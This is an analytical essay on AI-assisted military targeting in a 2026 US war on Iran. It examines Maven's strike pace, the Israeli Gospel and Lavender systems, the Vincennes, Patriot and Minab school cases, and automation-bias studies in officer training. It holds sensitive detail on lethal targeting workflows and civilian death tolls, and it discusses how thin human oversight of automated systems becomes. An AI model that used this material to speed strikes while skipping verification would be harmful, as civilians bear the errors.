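In the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets. A day has 86,400 seconds, so they struck one about every 86 seconds. That is not how long anyone spent examining a target, because many teams work at once. The average review time is:

(number of teams × hours each team spent reviewing) / number of candidates reviewed

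One team working for 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. Fifty such teams would have had 72 minutes for each. If those fifty teams also examined and rejected 2,000 other candidates, they would have had 24 minutes for each candidate. The Pentagon has published none of these numbers. An average would also hide wide variation, since a team might spend hours on a bunker in a city and seconds on a radar in the desert.

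One person may have to approve the work of every team, however many there are. If a single officer had approved every strike that day, she would have had at most 86 seconds for each, like the commander with her list of forty. It therefore matters how many officers had the authority to approve strikes, and whether they approved them before or during the attack.

Much of the examination of targets probably took place before the war. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, the first day's strikes came from a target list that Central Command had long kept. The pace later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. CSIS attributes that pace to aircraft maintenance and tired crews, and probably also to the list running out, because identifying and validating new targets takes time.

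Other official totals fit that account. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, declared under oath that American forces had used 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Subtracting the first day leaves about 1,000 targets over three days, or about 333 a day. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes Stanley's later total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of 342 a day, or about one every four minutes. So the 86-second figure mainly measures how fast the forces could attack targets they had already prepared.

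For a target prepared years earlier, the most important review is the last one, when someone checks that the site still matches its file. A long total review time would offer little assurance if most of the review took place before the site changed use, as may have happened with the school in Minab.

### How much of the speed comes from AI

CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the attack as nearly "double the scale" of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war. The two comparisons may use different measures.

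*Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, shows how much a campaign's apparent pace depends on what is counted. Airwars estimates that Israel hit about 2,000 targets in roughly the first four days, while the Israeli military counted 2,500 strikes and more than 5,000 bombs. Airwars also notes that Israel declared 1,600 targets hit in Lebanon on one day in September 2024, and 280 per day later that week. The number of targets a force can hit depends on its aircraft, bombs and the enemy's air defences, as well as its software.

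Official statements about time are just as hard to compare. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". A page later, Stanley wrote that the time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen "from weeks to hours". Both claims could be true if they describe different steps, but Stanley doesn't give the start or end point of either.

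It is not even clear which language model the military used. DefenseScoop noted that Cooper did not name any system when he praised AI in March. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude had powered Maven's language functions until then. But according to Common Dreams, Stanley said in a sworn declaration filed in a federal court in Mississippi that a version of xAI's Grok enabled the 2,000 strikes. The military may have used both. Either way, a commander learns little from hearing that a model "enabled" a strike unless she also hears whether it found the target, chose the weapon or summarised a document.

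Central Command's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, was somewhat more specific in a Bloomberg story that Jewish World Review reprinted. He said that AI screened data first so that analysts could concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. As with the list of forty vehicles, the analysts' verification would not cover whatever the software discarded.

### More users and faster options

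Maven's user base grew quickly during the war. Harper reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that it had risen from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000. But in May, Stanley told Congress that a fourfold increase had brought the total to over 50,000, which doesn't fit with Mazol's January figure unless the two officials counted users differently.

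*Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that by September every American combatant command used Maven, and that its use had expanded to supply chains, readiness and budgeting. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps widened its access under a licence that took effect on 1 October.

In a memo dated 9 March, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a formal programme with its own place in the budget by the end of September. He wrote that this would allow rigorous testing standards and clear accountability for performance, according to Bloomberg (2026). Maven had helped to strike its first thousand targets in Iran more than a week earlier.

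The Department of War launched Agent Network, a system of AI agents, in June to give commanders options "within seconds". The department says the system does not select or strike targets by itself. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports continuing concern about how much power such agents have and who governs them.

The seconds promised for producing options do not include the time needed to check them. If a staff used to spend two hours preparing options and twenty minutes verifying the chosen one, instant options would make the whole process seven times as fast. A commander under pressure will then see that the only time left to cut is the twenty minutes of verification.

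### Moving cargo and warning pilots

Some wartime uses of AI supported logistics rather than targeting. At US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, data scientists joined the operations floor and built about 33 applications in the first two weeks. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, describes two. One searched State Department cables for news that might affect transport, such as restrictions on flying over a country. The other summarised the past day's movements, including how many were late, in about 15 seconds, a task that had previously taken four or five people hours.

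A staff can easily check the second tool because the planes' arrival times are on record. To check the first, someone has to read a sample of the cables it left out. The task may be clerical, but its errors are not always minor, since a missed overflight ban could strand a shipment.

Air Force Special Operations Command used AI to warn aircraft of Iranian threats. Lieutenant General Michael Conley told senators that moving top-secret intelligence to a cockpit or a drone's control station used to take 20 to 30 minutes and now took two or three seconds. He said people were on the loop "instead of in the process the whole time". *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports his claim that data showed the tool had saved many aircraft, but Conley did not present the data.

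The case for speed is strong here because a warning that arrives after the missile is useless, and a false alarm usually leads only to a detour. But the tool also converts top-secret material to a lower classification, and nobody can take back a secret released by mistake. To support Conley's claim, the Air Force would have to compare losses and near misses on similar flights with and without the warnings.

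CSET proposes extending such software to ammunition resupply and to planning daily air operations, which now takes 72 hours. Its two case studies describe possible gains, not observed ones. CSET identifies the main obstacle as access to data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

### Gospel, Lavender and Delta

Israel used AI to generate targets on a large scale before the United States did. Its Gospel system mainly proposes buildings and other structures, and its Lavender system rates people. Airwars cites the Israeli magazine +972, which reported that before October 2023 the air force would have run out of targets of military value if it had struck 100 to 200 a day. Gospel removed that limit by supplying new targets quickly. According to the magazine, an operator reviewed each one only very briefly.

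In late 2023, the Israeli military described a more careful process, in which Gospel gives recommendations to a human researcher and the aim is for each recommendation to match the researcher's own identification completely. A high rate of agreement, like the commander's 39 approvals out of 40, would not show how carefully the researchers checked each recommendation.

Intelligence officers told +972 in 2024 that they spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked. The military replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. These accounts seem to conflict but could both be true, because the military described its rules, while the officers described what they did during one period, mostly for low-ranking suspects.

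One of the officers said he handled dozens of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, sixty targets take 20 minutes, so if his account is right, the length of the day does not explain why the reviews were so short. He may have had other duties, but it seems at least as likely that he and his superiors thought a longer review would add little, and giving reviewers more time would not change that view.

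The magazine's sources also gave an error rate, which is rarely available. They said a manual check of several hundred cases had found Lavender right about 90 percent of the time. This appears to be the share of marked people who belonged to an armed group, so it already takes the base rate into account. If it held for all 37,000 people the system reportedly marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly. But outsiders have not seen the sample and do not know what the checkers counted as membership or whether the threshold later changed.

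Ukraine's Delta is mainly a shared map that combines reports from units with data from sensors, and both front-line troops and headquarters use it. A drone crew that attacks a vehicle often films the result and can find out within minutes whether it identified the vehicle correctly, while an analyst in a distant headquarters who approves a building as a target may never find out who was inside. Delta's users therefore have a better chance to learn when to distrust their information, although no published study shows that they do.

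### Reports of speed and reports of harm

Officials and Palantir have reasons to publicise speed, since Stanley's statement to Congress also asks for investment and Palantir sells the product. Their numbers may still be accurate, but they chose which to release. Critics start with the damage. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a growing danger that people will rely too much on the system as targets come faster.

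Deaths alone cannot show that this happened. Airwars' figures for three earlier campaigns allow a rough comparison:

| Campaign | Declared targets | Targets per day | Civilians killed, at least | Deaths per 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US in Yemen, 2025 | 1,000 in 52 days | 19 | 258 | 26 |
| Israel in Iran, June 2025 | 900 in 12 days | 75 | 200 | 22 |
| Israel in Lebanon, first day of September 2024 escalation | 1,600 in 1 day | 1,600 | 271 | 17 |

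The slowest campaign has the highest ratio of civilian deaths to targets struck, and the fastest has the lowest, but Gaza does not fit this pattern. Israel struck about 478 targets a day there, and Airwars documented more than 6,000 civilian deaths in the first month. That is roughly 40 deaths per 100 targets if Israel kept up that pace all month.

None of this shows that speed is harmless. Airwars warns that the toll depends on the type of target, population density, the rules of engagement and the quality of intelligence. A legal strike on a correctly identified target can kill civilians, and a mistaken strike on an empty warehouse kills nobody, so neither the number of deaths nor the number of targets measures how often the targeting was correct.

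### The records that are missing

Maven may already hold much of the data an evaluator would need. Approvals pass through the software, which can also store damage assessments. For each candidate target, the evaluator would want to know when the software flagged it, how old the data was, which sources the reviewer opened, how long the review took and what the reviewer decided. Rejected candidates matter as much as approved ones, because a reviewer who never rejects anything may be adding nothing. A sample of objects that the software did not flag would show what it misses.

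Investigators would then have to establish what the targets really were, using evidence other than damage assessments, which may repeat the mistake that led to the strike. They could not check all 13,000 targets in Iran, but they could estimate the error rate from a random sample. If they examined 400 targets and found that 8 were not what the military had believed, the estimated error rate would be 2 percent, with a likely range of about 0.9 to 3.9 percent. That range implies about 110 to 510 mistaken targets across the campaign. Even a friendly investigator would struggle to reach many of the sites, and some of the evidence is under rubble.

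An error rate alone would not show whether Maven made the results better or worse. An evaluator would also need to know how a staff handled similar targets without it. The war provides no clean comparison because the same headquarters used Maven from the first day, but the Pentagon could set one up as the software spreads to more units. Before the next units receive their accounts, it could give them and experienced users the same exercise, with targets whose identity the organisers know, and repeat it once everyone has the software. The new units' improvement, minus the experienced users' improvement from practice alone, would be a fair estimate of what Maven adds.

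## Investigations of mistaken attacks

After a mistaken attack, investigators can sometimes examine records that outsiders cannot see during a war, and compare what a machine showed with what its operators thought it showed. Two well-documented cases, from 1988 and 2003, involve air defence systems much older than today's AI. Their crews had about a minute to assess what a computer showed them and decide whether to fire, the same task that worries people about AI now.

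### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which was flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing about 290 people. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The Navy's inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty 1988), does not support this account. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft".

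Aegis tracked the plane accurately. Its data showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and answering radio queries with an ordinary transponder code. Military aircraft could send such a code too, so it did not prove that the plane was an airliner.

A separate unit for querying transponders gave a misleading reading. It listened for replies from a chosen distance, which the operator had to change by hand to follow a moving plane. He had set it to the area around Bandar Abbas airport, which military aircraft also used. The unit picked up one reply with a code that American intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and the operator announced an F-14. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

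Most of the crew accepted this, though one officer suggested the plane might be commercial. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, intelligence had warned of an assault around 4 July, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The plane had left 27 minutes late and did not answer the ship's warnings.

When the plane was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Three others also believed it was descending, though perhaps not independently. Medical specialists who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone who is sure of a story misperceives facts that contradict it. The captain's air defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. He explained that data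 "to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning people he had found reliable.

The crew had seven minutes and five seconds between detecting the plane and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision and had less than a minute for the final judgement. He had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles, but he held back because the ship had detected no radar signals from the plane. As he waited, incorrect reports that the plane was descending reached him in the last 20 to 30 seconds.

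The crew of the *Vincennes* relied too much on one ambiguous reading and failed to read an accurate one, but nobody rejected the machine's advice. The four large screens that the senior officers watched could not show altitude as it changed, which made these mistakes easier to make. Rogers had also moved his best air defence officer to a seat beside him and replaced him with someone inexperienced. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought this had removed a double check on what the consoles showed.

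Crowe recommended that the Navy look into showing on the large screens whether a plane is climbing or descending, and into separating crucial data from the rest. He also wanted a formal procedure for designating targets near airliners. Crist suggested testing how stress affects crews in simulated battles. The Secretary of Defense approved the report and these additions in August 1988, and withdrew the letter of censure that Crist had issued to the air defence adviser.

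The inquiry could establish all this because the ship had recorded its own data, including every button operators pressed. Without those tapes, it would have had four witnesses who said the plane was descending. The tapes also showed errors in the Pentagon's first account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor at between 400 and 475 miles an hour.

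### Patriot batteries, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed its two crew. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the battery's computer displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery.

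This time the computer's classification was wrong. It sorted objects by flight path and other characteristics, including whether they answered an electronic friend-or-foe query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent towards base. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

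This is partly a base-rate problem, like the flagged buildings in the river town. When friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, most warnings can be false even if only a small share of those aircraft fit the criteria. Criteria for missiles that the enemy does not have add false alarms without detecting any missiles.

The friend-or-foe query should have prevented the mistake, but the Tornado did not reply. Its transponder had probably lost power, possibly without a warning in the cockpit. The battery's crew could also have queried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but they had not loaded the codes. The inquiry counts this as a contributory factor. If the whole transponder had lost power, though, the second query would have failed too.

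The Patriot crew believed that a missile was about to hit them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their belief that they were under attack gave them a strong reason not to wait, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence.

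They also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked without full links to headquarters, though a person still launched the missile.

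In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator orders each launch, so a person is in the loop. In automatic mode, the system engages tracks that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it, so the person is on the loop.

This distinction matters in the second case. In early April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that Patriot had mistaken this plane for an enemy missile too. Accounts differ on whether a person approved the shot. The AI Incident Database, which reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists the case as a misclassification followed by approval to fire. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the launchers were ordered to readiness while the system was in automatic mode, and that it then fired without a further command. If Scharre is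 right, a person decided to ready the launchers but not to fire them.

After the loss of the Tornado, British commanders required a transponder check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The published summary lists five of the inquiry's twelve recommendations. None of these would change Patriot's criteria or its crews' training, which were American responsibilities, although one is for British liaison officers to follow up on American action.

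The American account is narrower. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause and also cited the broad criteria and weak rules of engagement. Both accounts can be accurate about the transponder, but fixing transponders only reduces the chance of a false classification and doesn't help a crew recognise one when it occurs.

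John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied that second problem in Patriot crews after the shootdowns and set out his conclusions in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The computer does most of the classifying, so operators spend long periods watching it and rarely have to judge a difficult track themselves. When it makes a mistake, they have to notice and correct it within seconds. Hawley argues that people are poor at this kind of supervision, and that giving a person authority over an automated system does not by itself produce effective control. He criticised training that drilled crews in set routines, and wanted training that built the expertise needed to judge unclear situations.

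The job itself may give operators little practice with false classifications. If one appears in every 1,000 hours of duty, an operator who spends 1,000 hours a year at the console sees about one a year.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* puts the number of children killed at about 120. A UN mission counted 157 deaths in all, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports at least 168.

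Outsiders can learn a good deal about the site. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Livingstone cites satellite images analysed by Amnesty International that show a wall appearing between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. The school had its own website. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of an American-made Tomahawk missile striking next to the school.

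Nearly everything known about what happened inside the American headquarters comes from anonymous officials. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. According to TRT World's account of that report, Central Command officers had produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. If so, the file probably still listed the school as part of the naval base, and the people who approved the strike probably believed that it was. The Pentagon has not published what appeared on those people's screens.

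How long they had is also unknown, because the overall pace of that day's strikes does not show how much time anyone spent on this target. A hurried final check could explain why nobody caught the error that morning, but the military had already had about ten years since the wall appeared to correct the file.

Reports point to two different failures. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that senior officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The Decoder summarises a Los Angeles Times report, which says that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but that the note went unnoticed and the military's systems did not share data. Both accounts could be true, since the warnings were about old intelligence in general and the note was about one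 site. The failures would need different remedies, because connecting the databases might bring the note to whoever approves the target, but it would not make a commander act on a warning she had already received.

Another possible check was to ask an ally. Two Israeli officials told the Washington Post (2026) that nobody had discussed or cross-checked this target with the Israeli military beforehand. It is not publicly known whether Israel had newer information about the site.

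AI's role is disputed. Some press reports citing US officials blame over-reliance on it. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) relays a similar account from Semafor. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he was commenting on an inquiry that had not been published.

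These positions conflict less than they seem. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who say that AI-supported systems in the war largely did what their designers had programmed them to do. Software can work as programmed and still pass on a ten-year-old mistake. An officer who approves a mistaken target because a trusted system lists it has both made a human error and relied too much on the machine. Only the records of the approval could show whether this happened at Minab.

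The Pentagon assigned the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. According to lawmakers cited by KEYT, the general submitted a first version of the report in April, and Central Command then held on to it. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would not publish the report before the 3 November elections. The Pentagon had released nothing by 26 November.

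Nobody outside the military can say what it has changed. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, and calls for reform. The Decoder notes that AI is supposed to close the gaps the inquiry found, so people may cite the strike to argue for either more or less AI in targeting.

### Opposite mistakes

Neither the *Vincennes* case nor the Tornado case provides a general rule for how much crews should rely on their computers. The *Vincennes* case alone might lead a commander to conclude that crews should rely on them more, while the Tornado case suggests they should rely on them less. Even the *Vincennes* crew needed to trust the tracking data more and the single transponder reading less.

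A second source of information could have helped in each case, but only if someone had the job of checking it. On the *Vincennes*, it was a number on the adviser's console, which he could have read in a few seconds. For the Patriot crew, it was the wider air picture at headquarters, which they couldn't see because they lacked the equipment. At Minab, if the reports are right, it was an analyst's note, a recent photograph or the school's website. Another officer looking at the same outdated file would have added little, because people who rely on the same source tend to make the same errors.

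More time would not have helped equally in every case. It would probably have saved the Tornado. The crew of the *Vincennes* had already used the extra time it had and received a false report. At Minab, ten years did not help because either nobody compared the file with the site or those who saw the difference could not get the file corrected.

Correcting one mistake can also make the opposite one more likely. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the American frigate USS *Stark* by mistake. The Navy then revised its rules of engagement and stressed that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Crowe cites those rules in Rogers's defence. The *Stark* attack had made missing a threat seem worse, so captains could reasonably fire on weaker evidence. Fogarty's inquiry does not show that the older rules would have saved the airliner, but Rogers was following rules revised in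 response to the *Stark* attack.

### Causes without rates

Good records can show the order of events and which check failed. They are less useful for showing what would have happened otherwise. Crist thought that the false report of a descent may have been pivotal in Rogers's decision. Crowe, with the same evidence, thought it unlikely that this one report was decisive, since the plane was still approaching and had not answered. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* notes that another American ship, the USS *Sides*, judged the plane non-hostile seconds before the launch, which shows that a crew could reach the right answer. But the *Vincennes* was in a gunfight with a jammed gun, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the difference came from the crews themselves.

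Investigators also identify contributory factors by studying cases where something went wrong. The Tornado inquiry named eight, but other Patriot batteries may have had the same broad criteria and missing codes without shooting anyone down. Investigators would have to examine those batteries as well to find out how much each factor raised the risk.

Case reports cannot show how often people fail to correct a machine, because they cover only the errors that people missed. Suppose two navies use software that sometimes mistakes airliners for fighters. In the first navy, the software makes 100 such mistakes and the crews catch 98. In the second, it makes two and the crews catch neither. Both navies shoot down two airliners, so an investigator who sees only the shootdowns cannot tell which navy's crews correct more of the software's mistakes.

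Fogarty's report includes some evidence about encounters that did not end in an attack. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre in the week ending 13 July 1988, so American ships let many airliners pass. On 8 June, an American warship challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai and ordered a turn that nearly caused a collision with another airliner. That mistake is on record because Dubai's controllers protested. If a crew suspected that an aircraft was a fighter, then rechecked its altitude and decided it was an airliner, nobody had a reason to record it.

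## What leaders are taught and what the evidence says they need

Better training for the Patriot crew of 2003 would have fixed only part of the problem, because other people had set the broad criteria that produced the false alarm and decided what the crew would practise. Responsibility for AI in a headquarters is divided in a similar way. Operators run a system and act on what it shows. Staff officers plan with it, check its drafts and brief the commander. Senior leaders, who may never use the system themselves, decide where their forces use it, how much risk is acceptable and who answers for the result. For example, a general may decide that staff can use Maven to nominate buildings in a city as targets.

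People in different jobs need different lessons. The fullest public accounts of teaching about AI in professional military education (the schools and courses officers attend throughout their careers) are about staff officers.

### Building agents at Fort Leavenworth

The US Army Command and General Staff College teaches mid-career officers, many of them majors. Small Wars Journal's *Enabling Decision Dominance through Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) describes the college's "Complexity Toolkit", which covers data literacy, systems thinking, critical and creative thinking, and the basics of AI. Students learn the planning process before they speed it up with software. Over the year they move from simple prompts to building their own tools, such as ones that map an enemy's weak points or plan medical support. Instructors also had language models act as a higher headquarters in the capstone exercise,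 according to Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026). The 2025 account lists what students built but does not measure whether their plans improved.

In 2026 the Army Command and General Staff College added a 48-hour elective called AI Basics. Hauck (2026), in *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters*, reports that 130 students completed it, nearly two-thirds of whom had little or no experience using AI in operations. They learned how developers build and train language models, then made AI agents for problems in their next units. A Zambian lieutenant colonel, for instance, built one that helps soldiers understand doctrine. The instructors say everyone met the learning objectives, but the published evidence shows only that students finished their agents and liked the course, not whether they would notice when an agent was wrong.

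The college has also tried AI in a wargame. On 12 November 2025, 32 officers tested plans for a Pacific campaign, with an AI agent working out the results of each turn. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, reports that they first had two hours of instruction on using AI, writing prompts and overriding the output. In a fuller account, Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, instructors and students who took part report nine turns in under three hours, while teams working by hand managed one or two.

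The officers practiced correcting a machine. They made the enemy more lethal when the model underestimated enemy missile salvos, and they stopped supply units from moving without orders. The agent also caught a fuel shortage that the logistics planners had missed. But the account mentions no planted errors or answer key, so it cannot show how many of the agent's mistakes the officers missed.

The AI-assisted officers reportedly found 40 percent more risks and alternative branches of the plan. The article does not say who counted them or whether the extra risks were real. If the other teams played two turns, the AI-assisted officers found about a third as many risks per turn. The article also claims that hundreds of random simulations inside each turn made nine turns equal to 900. Rerunning the simulation shows how much luck affects one plan but does not examine a hundred different plans.

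The organisers want every field-grade officer, from major to colonel, to learn how to build agents that search documents, how to write prompts that embed doctrine, and how to quickly check and override the output. Most of these skills are about getting an answer from the software, but senior leaders most need to be able to check and override that answer quickly.

### From West Point to the war colleges

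Future officers now start learning about AI earlier. According to West Point's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, all first-year cadets from the class of 2029 onwards take AI105, an introduction to computing, cyberspace and AI. In a later core course, CY305, they use generative AI in practical projects. Cadets outside engineering can take three more courses, in programming, data engineering and building AI models, and the academy also offers an AI minor. The paper gives no measured results.

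The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but AI105 cannot explain their performance because they were tested in May 2025, before the class of 2029 arrived. The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits training more confidently than Kahn and colleagues do.

Another group of cadets helped a company develop training software in which users work through scenarios with autonomous weapons and receive an ethical score. West Point says its parts correspond to understanding, appreciation, choice and reasoning. Scoring decisions is better than counting attendance if people with high scores also make better decisions outside the software.

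The war colleges teach officers who may soon hold the most senior posts. *AI Enters the Classroom at the Marine War College* (2025) describes pilot programmes that use AI in staff planning, wargaming and decision exercises. The Army War College's online journal, War Room (2026), explains that the college is developing a wargame in which language models create detailed scenarios, so that students can practise building campaigns repeatedly. Army War College faculty also taught a two-day course called AI 201 to the Pennsylvania National Guard in February 2026. Smith (2026) says in *AI education enhances workforce productivity* that the course covered where AI can responsibly improve planning, operations and staff work.

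*Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that four commercial AI systems passed the college's oral examination in early 2026, with average grades from B+ to A. Students taking the examination know the twelve possible questions in advance. Examiners choose three, hear a five-minute answer to each and then question the student for ten minutes. Three panels examined the AI systems, which were given no course materials. The examiners knew they were questioning machines, and their comments ranged from calling a performance "barely passing" to placing a system among the best students in five years.

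Boyce and colleagues think the result shows a limit of the exam, and do not conclude that the systems have a senior officer's judgement. They suggest that asking the right questions may matter more than producing the right answers. Small Wars Journal (2026) also recommends that senior staff colleges concentrate on judgement, since AI already has the frameworks, vocabulary and history. An exam could test judgement by giving students a fluent AI-written strategy with a serious flaw and grading the questions they ask about it. The trial produced suitable material when ChatGPT described an outdated procurement process as current.

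### NATO's frozen middle

NATO's Task Force Maven is responsible for introducing the Maven Smart System across the alliance. Its director, the American colonel Arnel David, says in a November 2026 interview for Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* that generals and admirals understand the need for such tools, and that the obstacle is a "frozen middle" of his own peers who would rather stay with PowerPoint. He was then leading an AI wargaming experiment for NATO at Oxford Brookes University in Britain. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads the NATO command responsible for modernising its forces, has made AI training mandatory for officers there, according to Silver, Sick and colleagues (2026) in *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design*.

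David's account is based on impressions rather than a survey. The colonels' reluctance is algorithm aversion only if the software does their work better than they do. Some may prefer their slides, and others may have seen the software fail. A general may also be enthusiastic without knowing what the system gets wrong. NATO could give enthusiastic and reluctant officers the same tasks, plant some errors in the software's advice, and compare how many errors each group catches and how much good advice it rejects.

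Silver and colleagues also argue that resistance to AI comes from habit, because people treat it like a search engine and give up after one poor answer. They want structured training, and cite a study in which trained users of AI completed 12 percent more tasks and worked 25 percent faster than people who had no AI. These figures therefore combine the effects of the training and the tool.

### What a course leaves undone

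A randomised trial with doctors gives a better idea of what training in AI can and cannot do. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In summer 2025, each doctor diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

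Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for the rest. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the entire difference came from the three flawed cases, the doctors lost an average of about 28 points on each one.

Twenty hours of teaching, including critical evaluation, therefore left these doctors vulnerable. The teaching may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to test this. A related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also recruited doctors who had already had AI training. The 14-point gap may also overstate how much bad advice misled the doctors. The other group had correct advice for all six cases, so part of the gap may come from the help that group received. A group working without AI would have separated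 the two effects.

Long experience does not solve the problem either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. Experienced commanders may likewise resist bad advice better than their junior officers but still follow much of it.

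### Judging a machine's advice

Stating and scoring probabilities has some of the most direct support of any skill a senior leader needs. Friedman found that two minutes of reading made officials less overconfident, at least immediately afterwards. The AI's display can also help. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people relied on an AI more appropriately when it showed its confidence level, although in a headquarters this would help only if the stated confidence was accurate.

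Officers need scores because they may not be able to tell whether AI has improved or worsened their judgment. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students made diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26, and both groups rated the AI as more influential than the students whose accuracy stayed the same did. An end-of-course questionnaire could easily record both groups as satisfied users.

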